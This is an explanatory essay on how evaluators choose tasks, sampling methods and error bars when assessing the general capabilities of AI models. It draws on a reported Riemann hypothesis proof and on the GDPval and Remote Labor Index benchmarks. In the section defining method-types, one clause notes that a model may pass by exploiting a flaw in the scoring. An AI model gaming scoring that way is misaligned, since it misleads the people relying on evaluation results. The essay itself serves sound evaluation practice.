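# Choosing Tasks and Methods When Evaluating the General Capabilities of AI Models

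## What a claim of general capability says

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The evaluator gives the model a limited number of problems, scores its answers, and then makes a broader claim, such as that the model can write software or do legal research. Developers rely on such claims when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and regulators rely on them when deciding where to intervene. Nobody can test a model on every program it might write, so the broader claim is an inference from the few programs the evaluator did test. The quality of that inference depends largely on how the evaluator chose the problems and what help the model had with them.

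### One proof and the claims people might draw from it

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers the next day and found every step valid.

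Someone could draw any of these claims from the event:

1. "Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis." This takes a valid proof and a formal statement that matches the original conjecture, and nothing else.
2. "Claude can prove the Riemann hypothesis." Alpöge has dropped out, and a single event has become a standing ability. The claim assumes that Claude would get there again from a fresh start, and without a mathematician. Alpöge's own letter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reprints in part, gives some reason to doubt the last bit: Alpöge describes steering the work to the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."
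3. "Claude can solve open problems like this one." Now somebody has to say what "like this one" means. The claim also assumes that the Riemann hypothesis is a fair specimen of the group, and not an oddity that happened to suit the model.
4. "Claude can prove research-level theorems." This assumes that success in number theory carries over to topology, combinatorics and the rest.
5. "Claude is good at mathematics." This assumes that proving a given statement can stand in for everything else mathematicians do. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, an analysis of an earlier model, lists some of what its tests could not measure: making interesting conjectures, generalizing known results, and carrying a technique from one field into a seemingly unrelated one.

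A success is especially weak evidence for the wider claims when people pick it out after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the proof avoids this problem. With earlier results, one could fairly ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that turned out to be easy for it, but people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis in advance for decades. This answers the worry about selection, but the proof is still only one example.

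Larger samples have the same trouble if nobody reports the failures. In summer 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no real progress in a decade, at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. A much larger OpenAI release in October did include the number of failures. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9.3%. Full solutions made up 63% of the 372, so the rate falls to about 5.9% if special cases and other partial results are excluded. Either rate is remarkably high for open problems. Leech and colleagues compare the result with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the gap is hard to interpret without knowing which problems went into each pool. OpenAI had tried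 a cleaner design in February for *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), when it ran a model on all ten problems of a challenge written by outside experts, a small sample but one that OpenAI did not choose.

### From a domain to a score

A task instance is one concrete problem, such as a single maze or conjecture, with its own input and test of success. Instances that share a structure or a source form a task family, and results within a family tend to be correlated. The domain is all the tasks that a claim is about, including those that nobody will ever test. A score is a number that summarizes the results on the tested instances.

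A method-type is a class of ways of solving a task. The evaluator permits some method-types, such as giving a single answer, using tools or making many attempts. The model then follows a particular one, such as working the answer out, recalling it from training or exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its state and turns its output into actions. The method-types and the scaffold matter to a claim of general capability as much as the problems do. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at roughly three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. One of the most striking results, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis,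 did not come from the standard procedure, so it should probably not count as evidence of what one prompt and three hours can achieve.

A capability claim needs to specify both the system evaluated and the conditions of the evaluation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates these into the evaluated subject and its operational context. The evaluated subject covers the system's name and version, its architecture where known, and whether it has had extra training. The operational context covers the settings, tools, budget and mode of access.

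The evaluator chooses a domain, samples instances from it, runs the model on them with certain method-types permitted, computes a score, and treats that score as a claim about the domain. In the October case, the domain might be "open problems in mathematics", the sample is the 4,000, and the score is 9.3% or 5.9%. If the 4,000 lean towards certain fields, the claim will be biased towards those fields too, however carefully anyone checks the proofs.

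Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, puts this into notation. A task M is a set of instances, and a list of parameters picks out each instance μ:

μ = M(x₁, …, xₙ)

For mazes the parameters are the width, the height, the layout of the walls and the position of the goal. (Burden's "task" is a family in the vocabulary above; a domain will usually hold many.) The instances come from a distribution p_M, which may follow how often each kind turns up in the world or how much the evaluator cares about it. A system π gives a response R(π, μ), say 1 for a solved maze and 0 otherwise. Since the same system can do well on one run and badly on the next, Burden defines performance on an instance as an expected value:

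ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)]

The expected performance over the whole task is the sum of ψ weighted by p_M, and the average score on a test is an estimate of that sum.

A system's average score depends on the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose a system solves every maze up to 20 by 20 and none larger. It will score 80% if four-fifths of the test mazes are within that size, and 30% if three-tenths are. Burden calls both tests performance-oriented evaluation. Capability-oriented evaluation would instead report a property of the system, here the largest maze it reliably solves, which doesn't change with the mix of mazes. That is clearly more useful to know, though harder to measure, because the evaluator must first understand what makes an instance difficult. Size is a decent guess for mazes, but it is much less obvious what makes an open conjecture difficult.

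Results also do not always match difficulty. Burden imagines the chess computer Deep Blue beating a world champion and then losing to an amateur, and asks whether such a system is good at chess. An average score would hide this inconsistency, and a single difficulty threshold would misdescribe it. Testing the whole range of the task is impractical because the number of instances needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten values per parameter, three parameters give a thousand combinations and six give a million.

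### Reliable success when the model "tries"

This still leaves open what it means to have a capability. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, base their answer on older work on human abilities. Roughly, they hold that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried".

They bring in trying because they reject a simpler view, which they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do X if there are conditions in which it reliably gets X right. Their counterexample is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have seen all these vases before, with labels, or he may be sorting them by condition, and the forgeries just happen to be the battered ones. In either case, he can't detect forgeries. Similarly, if a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, its correct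 answer to 23 + 34 is no evidence that it can add.

A model "tries" to do X, in the sense used here, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. This involves no will or effort. Harding and Sharadin offer a two-part behavioral test for addition. The output should change when something relevant changes, such as 23 becoming 24, and stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as "plus" replacing the plus sign. A model instructed to print 57 fails the first part, and one instructed to print a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second. A model that passes both parts can still get its sums wrong, in which case it has tried to add and failed.

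"Reliably" means across a range of instances. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a program that picks every word fragment at random. It has a minute chance of printing any text, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody would say it can prove anything. They rightly set no general threshold for reliability, because it depends on what is at stake. A model that adds correctly once in a thousand attempts can't add, but one that produces hate speech once in a thousand attempts may be a serious concern.

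Harding and Sharadin's procedure requires the evaluator to test the model on many instances and repeat the run under several sets of background conditions, which include the prompt, the sampling settings (how much randomness goes into the output) and the scaffold. The evaluator also perturbs the inputs to find the outputs on which the model was trying, and discards the rest. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions. If a model faces 200 problems, tries on 120 and solves 108 of those, its plain success rate is 54% and its rate when trying is 90%. A model that tries on only 10 and solves 9 also scores 90%. Harding and Sharadin are wary of such cases, and an evaluator should publish the number of discarded outputs next to the rate.

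All these conditions count as external because Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters and architecture. They admit that this is partly convention. A scaffold that stays fixed in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model, and a very elaborate one makes a new system. They also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do using it. This distinction is important in the Riemann case, where "Alpöge can prove the Riemann hypothesis using Claude" has much better support than "Claude can prove the Riemann hypothesis."

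The behavioral test has limits, several of which its proposers acknowledge. In translation, nearly any change to the input matters, so there is nothing to hold constant. No behavioral test can distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same behavior. Training might also work so well that a model never tries to produce hate speech under any prompt. It might be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. The test also suits addition far better than research mathematics, where a small change to a conjecture may make it trivial or false. However, a model is unlikely to produce a proof that passes a computer's line-by-line check by accident. In mathematics, the main question is therefore whether the model succeeds "reliably", and judging that depends on how many problems it faced and who chose them.

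### Three meanings of a score

Two evaluators who agree on the instances and conditions can still interpret the same results differently. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every score presupposes a theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. They take their candidate theories from the testing of humans.

Nearly all AI benchmarks define capability as an average. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, φ = θ + ε, where the error averages out to zero. Capability is then the mean success rate over the test's items (its individual instances), and every item counts the same.

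Item response theory treats capability as a latent ability, a hidden quantity that the answers only hint at. The probability that a model gets item i right is

Pr(correct) = σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here θ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the item's difficulty, and aᵢ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones.

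Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single number with a list of named skills, each of which the AI model has or lacks. For example, computing 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. A model with both skills gets it right except for an occasional slip, and a model missing either skill gets it right only by a lucky guess or a shortcut. If slips happen 10% of the time and lucky guesses or shortcuts succeed 20% of the time, the success rates are 90% and 20%. These skill lists may not rank models, since a model that can only add is neither above nor below one that can only subtract.

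In the invented results below, comparing two models by their average scores gives a different result from comparing them by latent ability. Both models answer the same ten items, which are equally difficult (b = 0). Six items discriminate weakly (a = 0.5) and four discriminate strongly (a = 2).

| Model | Weak items solved (of 6) | Strong items solved (of 4) | Average score | Estimated ability θ |
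|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 70% | −0.11 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 60% | 1.04 |

Model A has the higher average score but the lower estimated ability, θ. The best-fitting θ depends on the answers only through the sum of the discriminations of the solved items, which is 6 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 5 for A and 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 2 = 9 for B. If all the items had the same discrimination, the two rankings would always agree, however much the items differed in difficulty.

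Reversals like this are probably not typical. When Jo and Wilson ran seven open models on eight language and reasoning tasks, ranking the models by average score and by latent ability gave mostly the same order. However, one model had equal accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the task with the easier questions. Two skill-based analyses of the same answers also gave different results for the models' social reasoning. One rated it higher because it included an extra skill, world knowledge, that could account for poor answers on movie recommendations.

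Jo and Wilson decline to name a best theory and ask evaluators to state which one they use on an "Evaluation Card". That seems right, but the claim being made narrows the choice of theory. If the claim is about how often a model will succeed on work that resembles the test, the average score is the natural measure. If the claim is that the model has a particular skill, an average over mixed items will not support it. All the theories also treat mistakes as random, which is a weakness when the test-taker is an AI model, because a change of wording or settings can push its results consistently in one direction.

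### Validity, reliability and inability

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the capability that the evaluator says it measures. If Kevin sees only Yuan dynasty vases, the results are evidence about Ming forgeries only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Evaluators check validity by asking whether different tests of the same capability agree, whether results diverge between tests of different capabilities, and whether the test resembles the conditions of real use. A test can also be valid for one kind of test-taker but not for another. Burden notes that a dog would score zero on a written intelligence test that works well for people, at least partly because dogs can't read.

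A test is reliable to the degree that its scores or rankings would stay the same with other, equally acceptable tasks or conditions. (Harding and Sharadin use "reliably" differently, to describe a model's successes.) A maze test might rank ten models identically every time and still provide almost no evidence about their mathematical ability.

On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, to support a claim of ability, an evaluator has to find one set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds when it tries. A claim of inability means that no such set exists, but an evaluator can test only some sets of conditions. Before the proof of November 2026, Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reported a failed attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. The report was accurate, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that the problem was beyond Claude and Alpöge.

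## Defining the domain and drawing tasks from it

It is hard to say which open problems are "like" the Riemann hypothesis, so it helps to start with a more ordinary claim, such as that a model can do a small company's bookkeeping. To support this claim, an evaluator has to turn it into perhaps a few hundred task instances, and a poor decision at any step can bias the score.

### From a claim to a set of tasks

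The evaluator starts by stating the domain. For a claim about bookkeeping, this means specifying which companies and which country's tax rules the claim covers, and whether bookkeeping includes phoning a supplier about a missing invoice. If the evaluator skips this step, the domain becomes whatever the dataset contains, while readers imagine something wider.

The next step is to list the dimensions along which the tasks vary. One is subject, such as payroll, sales tax, or bank reconciliation (checking a company's records against its bank statements). Another is length, which METR, an organization that tests AI agents, uses to order its task suites. Tasks also vary in context, meaning how much material the model has to read and whether somebody has already gathered it. They vary in how clear the goal is, with "Match these two statements" being much clearer than "the accounts look wrong, please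 fix them", and in how many tools they need. The main risk is overlooking a dimension, because every task may then have the same value on it. For example, if all the accounts in a test are tidy, nobody will learn how the model copes with a shoebox of receipts.

The evaluator then divides the domain into families of tasks, such as reconciliation and payroll. If a family is too broad, good results on its easy tasks can hide bad results on the rest.

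Each family also needs a share of the total. The score for the domain is then Burden's weighted sum, taken over k families instead of single instances:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where s is the success rate on a family, w is its share, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose reconciliation is 60% of a bookkeeper's work, payroll 30% and year-end accounts 10%, and a model succeeds on 90%, 50% and 20% of them respectively. Its score is 71%. A test with equal numbers of each would give 53%. Shares can also follow wages, or the damage a mistake would do, and reasonable people will disagree about which is best. An evaluator who publishes the results for each family lets readers apply their own weights. However, no choice of weights can make up for a family with no instances at all.

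After drawing or writing the tasks, the evaluator discards broken ones, such as those with missing files, ambiguous requests or wrong answer keys. This is necessary, but it can bias the sample toward easier tasks, because messy tasks are more likely to look broken and are often hard. The evaluator should also check some of the tasks that models passed, because inspecting only the failures removes errors that count against the models and leaves in errors that count in their favor.

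### More combinations than anyone can test

If n dimensions have v₁, v₂, …, vₙ possible values, the number of combinations is

N = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

If each of n dimensions has v values, there are vⁿ combinations. This exponential growth ruled out full coverage of Burden's mazes. For bookkeeping, five subjects, four lengths, three levels of context, two levels of clarity and three sets of tools give 360 combinations. Adding the company's industry, with four values, raises the total to 1,440.

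Realistic tasks also take a long time to grade. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare each model's output with a human's for *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts made nine for each of 220 tasks, so testing one model took roughly 2,000 hours of expert time.

One way evaluators can decide what to cover is to hold a dimension fixed and narrow the claim to match. GDPval does this with context by including all the background the model needs in every prompt. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues varied only the amount of context, and the models did worse when they got less.

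Another option is to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. Four dimensions with three values each give 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tasks can cover every pair of values from any two dimensions. This works if models mostly fail when two conditions occur together, such as a long task and a vague goal, but it can miss failures that require three conditions at once.

Evaluators can also concentrate on the combinations that involve the most money or occur most often. Drawing tasks at random from real work automatically favors common combinations and rarely includes uncommon ones. If a rare combination is dangerous, the evaluator has to add it deliberately and report its results separately from the average.

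### Where the instances come from

Most published benchmarks do not draw their instances at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, starting from 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small OpenAI model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts chose the final 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

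They found that about 39% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easy to get; 12.3% relied on it entirely and 27.0% in part. Of all the benchmarks, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources. (The paper's recommendations give 27.0% as the total for convenience sampling and 38.2% as the total for all reuse, but neither figure fits the detailed results.) Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% used it alone. The most common approach, at 55.2%, was targeted sampling, in which a benchmark's creators define a space of tasks and deliberately pick items from it.

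These percentages are rough. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences. The overall pattern is probably still right. Each way of drawing instances has its own bias.

**Convenience sampling** carries over the biases in which data was available. ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, was for years the standard test of object recognition. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis in which 45% of ImageNet's images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Without this kind of check, it is often hard to guess which way a sample is biased.

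**Human exams** have good questions and known answers, but they are written for people. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its writers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it does on the same kinds of problems with larger numbers, where language models have struggled. A model with a calculator might not have this weakness, but other limitations would remain. Exam questions are short, include everything the candidate needs, and have a single right answer. Old exams are also likely to be in a model's training data.

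In **stratified sampling**, evaluators fix each task family's share in advance and then draw tasks at random within each family. In theory this is the best of the methods, but a random draw needs a list to draw from, and nobody has a list of all the bookkeeping tasks that small companies did last year. Evaluators often set the shares carefully and then fill each family with whatever tasks they can find. The families also come from somebody's classification, which may group together tasks that are very different for a model.

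**Records of real work** provide tasks that are less artificial than exam questions. Bean and colleagues found complete real-world tasks in fewer than 10% of benchmarks. Drawing tasks from records favours work that leaves a record, that someone is allowed to share, and that a grader can judge afterwards. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, also finds that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows, so a sample of old projects gradually stops resembling what clients want.

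An employer can avoid the problem of access by testing models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) did this at the research group Epoch AI, with tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. The resulting claim is about one small organization, but its scope is clear.

In **expert selection**, people who know the field choose the tasks, and they probably favor ones that are interesting or easy to explain to an outsider. GLUE, a well-known benchmark of "general language understanding", began with an informal survey of its creators' colleagues that produced 30 proposals. Eight or nine made it into the final version. Raji and colleagues point out that GLUE has nothing on pragmatics (how context affects meaning) and does not properly test negation.

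GLUE's creators also rejected proposals for "insufficient headroom", meaning that existing systems already did too well on them. **Keeping only the items that models fail** is an extreme version of this. Such filtering is sensible because a test on which every model scores 98% can't distinguish between them, but the resulting score is a poor measure of how often models fail in the domain.

A test made only of items that a particular model failed can't show what share of a domain a model can handle. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 1,000 items, and its failures are random. The evaluator runs the model once and keeps the 100 or so items it failed. On a second run, the same model will solve about 90 of those 100 and appear to have improved enormously. If the model instead fails the same 100 items every time, it will score zero on the new test, although it can solve 90% of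 the domain. Another model that is equally good overall but has different weak spots would score far higher. Real cases lie somewhere in between. Such tests are still useful for finding weaknesses, and for tracking later models if the evaluator says which models were used to filter the items.

Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling, and argue that a small, well-designed set can be more valid and cheaper to run than a large one. They ask authors to check the quality of every item and to include reworded versions, since small changes in wording can affect a model's answer. They prefer new data to old, but say that authors who reuse a dataset should document its limitations and compare results on the old and new versions. This is good advice, although random sampling is hard in the many domains that have no list to sample from.

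### Two suites built from paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both came out in October 2025 and draw their tasks from paid professional work, but their first results were very different.

Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval from the top down. They took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. To decide which occupations were mostly digital, they had a model classify each task listed for an occupation in O\*NET, the US government's database of jobs. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The full selection process left 44 of the 831 occupations in the wage data.

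Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Every task went through at least three rounds of human review. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each. Every occupation therefore counts equally, regardless of how many people work in it or what they earn, so a GDPval score is not a percentage of GDP, though the name might suggest it is.

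GDPval leaves out manual work, communication with other people, proprietary software, and tasks that involve personal data or a lot of tacit knowledge. Its tasks also don't require finding out what the client wants, because each request contains everything needed. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from the company Snorkel AI, which cover 36 more occupations. The median new task takes an expert four hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval, and comes with six reference files instead of one. According to the paper, the new tasks are not a GDP-weighted sample either.

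In GDPval's first results, experts making blind comparisons rated the output of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI later reported roughly 74% for the top model. That figure predates the models of autumn 2026, which outside testers such as Artificial Analysis (2026) have also run on GDPval tasks.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork and removed those that didn't suit a standard test, which left 43. They then advertised in each category for freelancers willing to sell samples of past work, and paid an average of $41 per project. A smaller number of projects came from outside Upwork's categories or from work the team found online. Of the 550 initial projects, 240 passed review, covering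 23 of the categories.

Freelancers partly chose which past projects to include, and there is no way to know how typical those projects were. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours, and their length matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. This is reassuring, but projects of similar length can still differ in every other way.

RLI excludes physical work, tutoring and other work with clients, team projects, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes back-end software development, because graders could not easily judge it on the web platform they used. That last exclusion probably lowered the scores, since AI agents are relatively good at programming.

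Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. Manus, the best agent at launch, met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Its score falls to 1.2% when projects are weighted by dollar value, because the ones it passed were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total.

Scores have risen quickly since. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, later listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 41.3% for that model. Part of the rise is due to changes in the test conditions. The original limit was $30 of computation per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for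 Fable 5, and a second agent criticized the first one's drafts.

### Why the two pictures differ

Both studies tested GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none of the three passed more than 2.1% of the RLI projects. The gap between 47.6% and 2.5% therefore does not come from testing different models.

Length alone probably doesn't explain much of the difference between results on RLI and GDPval, even though the median RLI project takes a person about five times as long as the median GDPval task. The Center for AI Safety found that success on RLI does not fall as human completion time rises. Models finish some work in minutes that would take a person hours, such as digital art or coding, and fail at some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music.

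The kind of work matters more. GDPval has many documents, spreadsheets and slides, while RLI deliberately has less writing, research and software, and more architecture, animation, audio and 3D design. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents' rare successes on RLI were mostly in audio, images, report writing and simple web graphics. Many failures came from projects where the agent needed to view or interact with its own work to notice what was wrong.

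More also has to go right in an RLI project than in a GDPval task, which is usually one piece of work with clear instructions. An RLI project includes everything the client paid for, and one bad component can make the whole project fail. In the first round, 35.7% of the AI deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files.

The standard for success can change the result of an evaluation even when the tasks stay the same. Hong and colleagues graded the leading models on Epoch AI's own tasks using a rubric that awards partial credit, and the models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

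GDPval is more relevant to a manager who wants a first draft of a report, and RLI is more relevant to somebody about to commission an animated advertisement. Neither score estimates the share of all paid work that AI can do, because neither team drew its tasks from all paid work.

### Can any set of tasks represent general ability?

Raji and colleagues think the idea of a "general" benchmark is a mistake. Their paper's title comes from a children's book in which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

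Raji and colleagues argue that a dataset is always finite, and that particular people make it in a particular place for particular reasons. In their view, a benchmark of general language understanding would need tasks chosen systematically, from a theory of what understanding involves, but the benchmark's creators chose what was available. Once a benchmark is labelled "general", researchers compete on it and companies advertise with it. In 2021, Microsoft described its model's score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues don't think a larger benchmark would help, because it would still leave out much of the world. They would keep benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks and investigate broader abilities by other means, such as error analysis and tests designed to expose particular weaknesses.

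One reply is that finite samples often support general claims. A pollster can learn a good deal about a country from a thousand people if they define the population and sample from it in a known way. An evaluator can do the same by limiting the claim to a stated domain that can be sampled, such as "projects in these 43 Upwork categories" rather than "language understanding." This reply concedes a lot to Raji and colleagues, whose first recommendation is very similar, but it still allows claims about breadth. Good results across 44 occupations are evidence of broader ability than good results on programming alone, even if 44 occupations are far from everything.

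People tend to leave out a domain's limits when they summarize the results, and sometimes even the evaluators do. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could pass every RLI project and still do worse than people on the kinds of work they excluded. Yet in the caption to their first chart of results, they conclude that "most economically valuable remote work" was far beyond the agents they tested.

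They also suggest a way to draw a more general conclusion from a finite suite of tasks. An AI that could do all current remote work "without overfitting", they argue, would probably have many of the same general cognitive skills as people, and could therefore learn new jobs as they appeared. This is plausible, but it depends on a theory about why the model succeeds, rather than on an inference from a sample to the domain it came from. The argument relies mostly on the condition "without overfitting", which an evaluator can't check without tasks from outside the suite.

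## How many tasks, task families and test conditions are needed

GDPval's public set has 220 tasks, and the Remote Labor Index has 240 projects. Whether a couple of hundred tasks are enough depends on how strongly results correlate across tasks and on the claim the evaluator wants to make.

### Tasks that come in families

The usual margin of error assumes that every task is an independent draw from the domain. If a model succeeds on a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error (roughly, the typical gap between the measured rate and the true one) is

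SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. A model that solves 60% of 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points and a margin of about 7, so its true rate is probably between 53% and 67%.

Tasks from one family are not independent. A model that can't read the files from a certain accounting program will fail every bookkeeping task that uses them, and ten such failures tell the evaluator little more than one. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

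D = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of tasks in each family, and r is the correlation between results on two tasks from the same family. Dividing the total number of tasks by D gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

Suppose the 200 tasks come from 20 families of 10, and r is 0.5. Then D is 5.5, and the 200 tasks give as much information as about 36 independent ones. At 60% success, the margin is 16 points instead of 7. Adding tasks to the same families would barely reduce it. With 50 tasks in each family, or 1,000 in all, the effective number rises only to 39, and it can never exceed the number of families divided by r, which is 40. Spreading the original 200 tasks over 100 families of two would raise the effective number to 133 and reduce the margin to about 8 points.

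The same formula also gives the number of tasks needed when planning an evaluation. A margin of error of 5 points at a 60% success rate requires about 369 independent tasks. If r is 0.5, it requires 554 tasks in families of two, or 2,030 in families of ten.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued for this kind of correction at a time when most reports on language models gave no error bars at all. For families of unequal size, Miller calculates a clustered standard error directly from the results:

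SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same family. If a model tends to do well or badly on whole families, most of these products are positive and the error grows.

The size of the correction varies a lot. Miller ran Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the clustered error was 3.05 times the simple one. On MGSM, which has 250 school math problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies an r of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. An evaluator therefore has to measure r, because a guess could be far off.

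*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured the error from skipping the correction. Its main test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of each math problem from a template. When the problems came from fewer templates, the simple 95% interval stayed about as wide, but the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 54%. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the simple standard error was 3.4 points. Correcting for the design effect raised it to 9.4, close to the measured spread of 9.2.

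A suite with few families also contains little evidence about how much families differ. *How Many Sources* gets this evidence from a pilot on earlier results. Evaluators can resample whole families at random, as METR does for its time horizons, but resampling can't show what the families missing from the suite are like.

GDPval also groups its tasks into families, with five public tasks for each of 44 occupations. If r within an occupation were 0.2 (an invented figure), the 220 public tasks would carry as much information as about 122 independent ones, and the full set of 1,320 as much as about 194. Six times as many tasks would give only about 60% more information.

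This calculation assumes that the claim extends to other occupations. If the claim is only about those 44, the evaluator has covered them all, and differences between them no longer add error. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Capability claims are nearly always about generalized accuracy, which needs a wider error bar because the evaluator might have drawn other questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

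### Error bars on small suites

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, object that many of the most interesting suites have too few tasks for this approximation. If a model solves 20 tasks out of 20, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean the evaluator is certain that the model never fails. The 95% Wilson interval, which is an older formula for proportions, runs from about 84% to 100%.

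Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations in which they knew the true success rate. With 100 independent tasks, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and a simple Bayesian method did better on small samples. When the tasks came in groups, even intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors were too narrow on small suites. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave accurate intervals at every size.

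The simple error bar is familiar and works well on suites with thousands of questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept this, but point out that nobody knows in advance how many tasks are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to run. They are probably right that evaluators should switch. Still, the choice among intervals that assume independent tasks matters much less than accounting for task families. The simple interval can contain the true value 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, while an interval that ignores families can contain it only 54% of the time. The choice matters most when a suite has few families, or when a model passes or fails nearly every task.

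Some of the error can be removed without writing new tasks. If two models attempt the same tasks, they will usually find many of the same ones hard, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison. With a correlation c between their scores, the standard error of the difference is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2c × SE(A) × SE(B))

When two models' scores each have a standard error of 3.5 points, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points if the models attempted separate sets of tasks. It is about 7 points if they attempted the same tasks and the correlation between their scores, c, is 0.5. A gap of 8 points would therefore be significant only in the second case.

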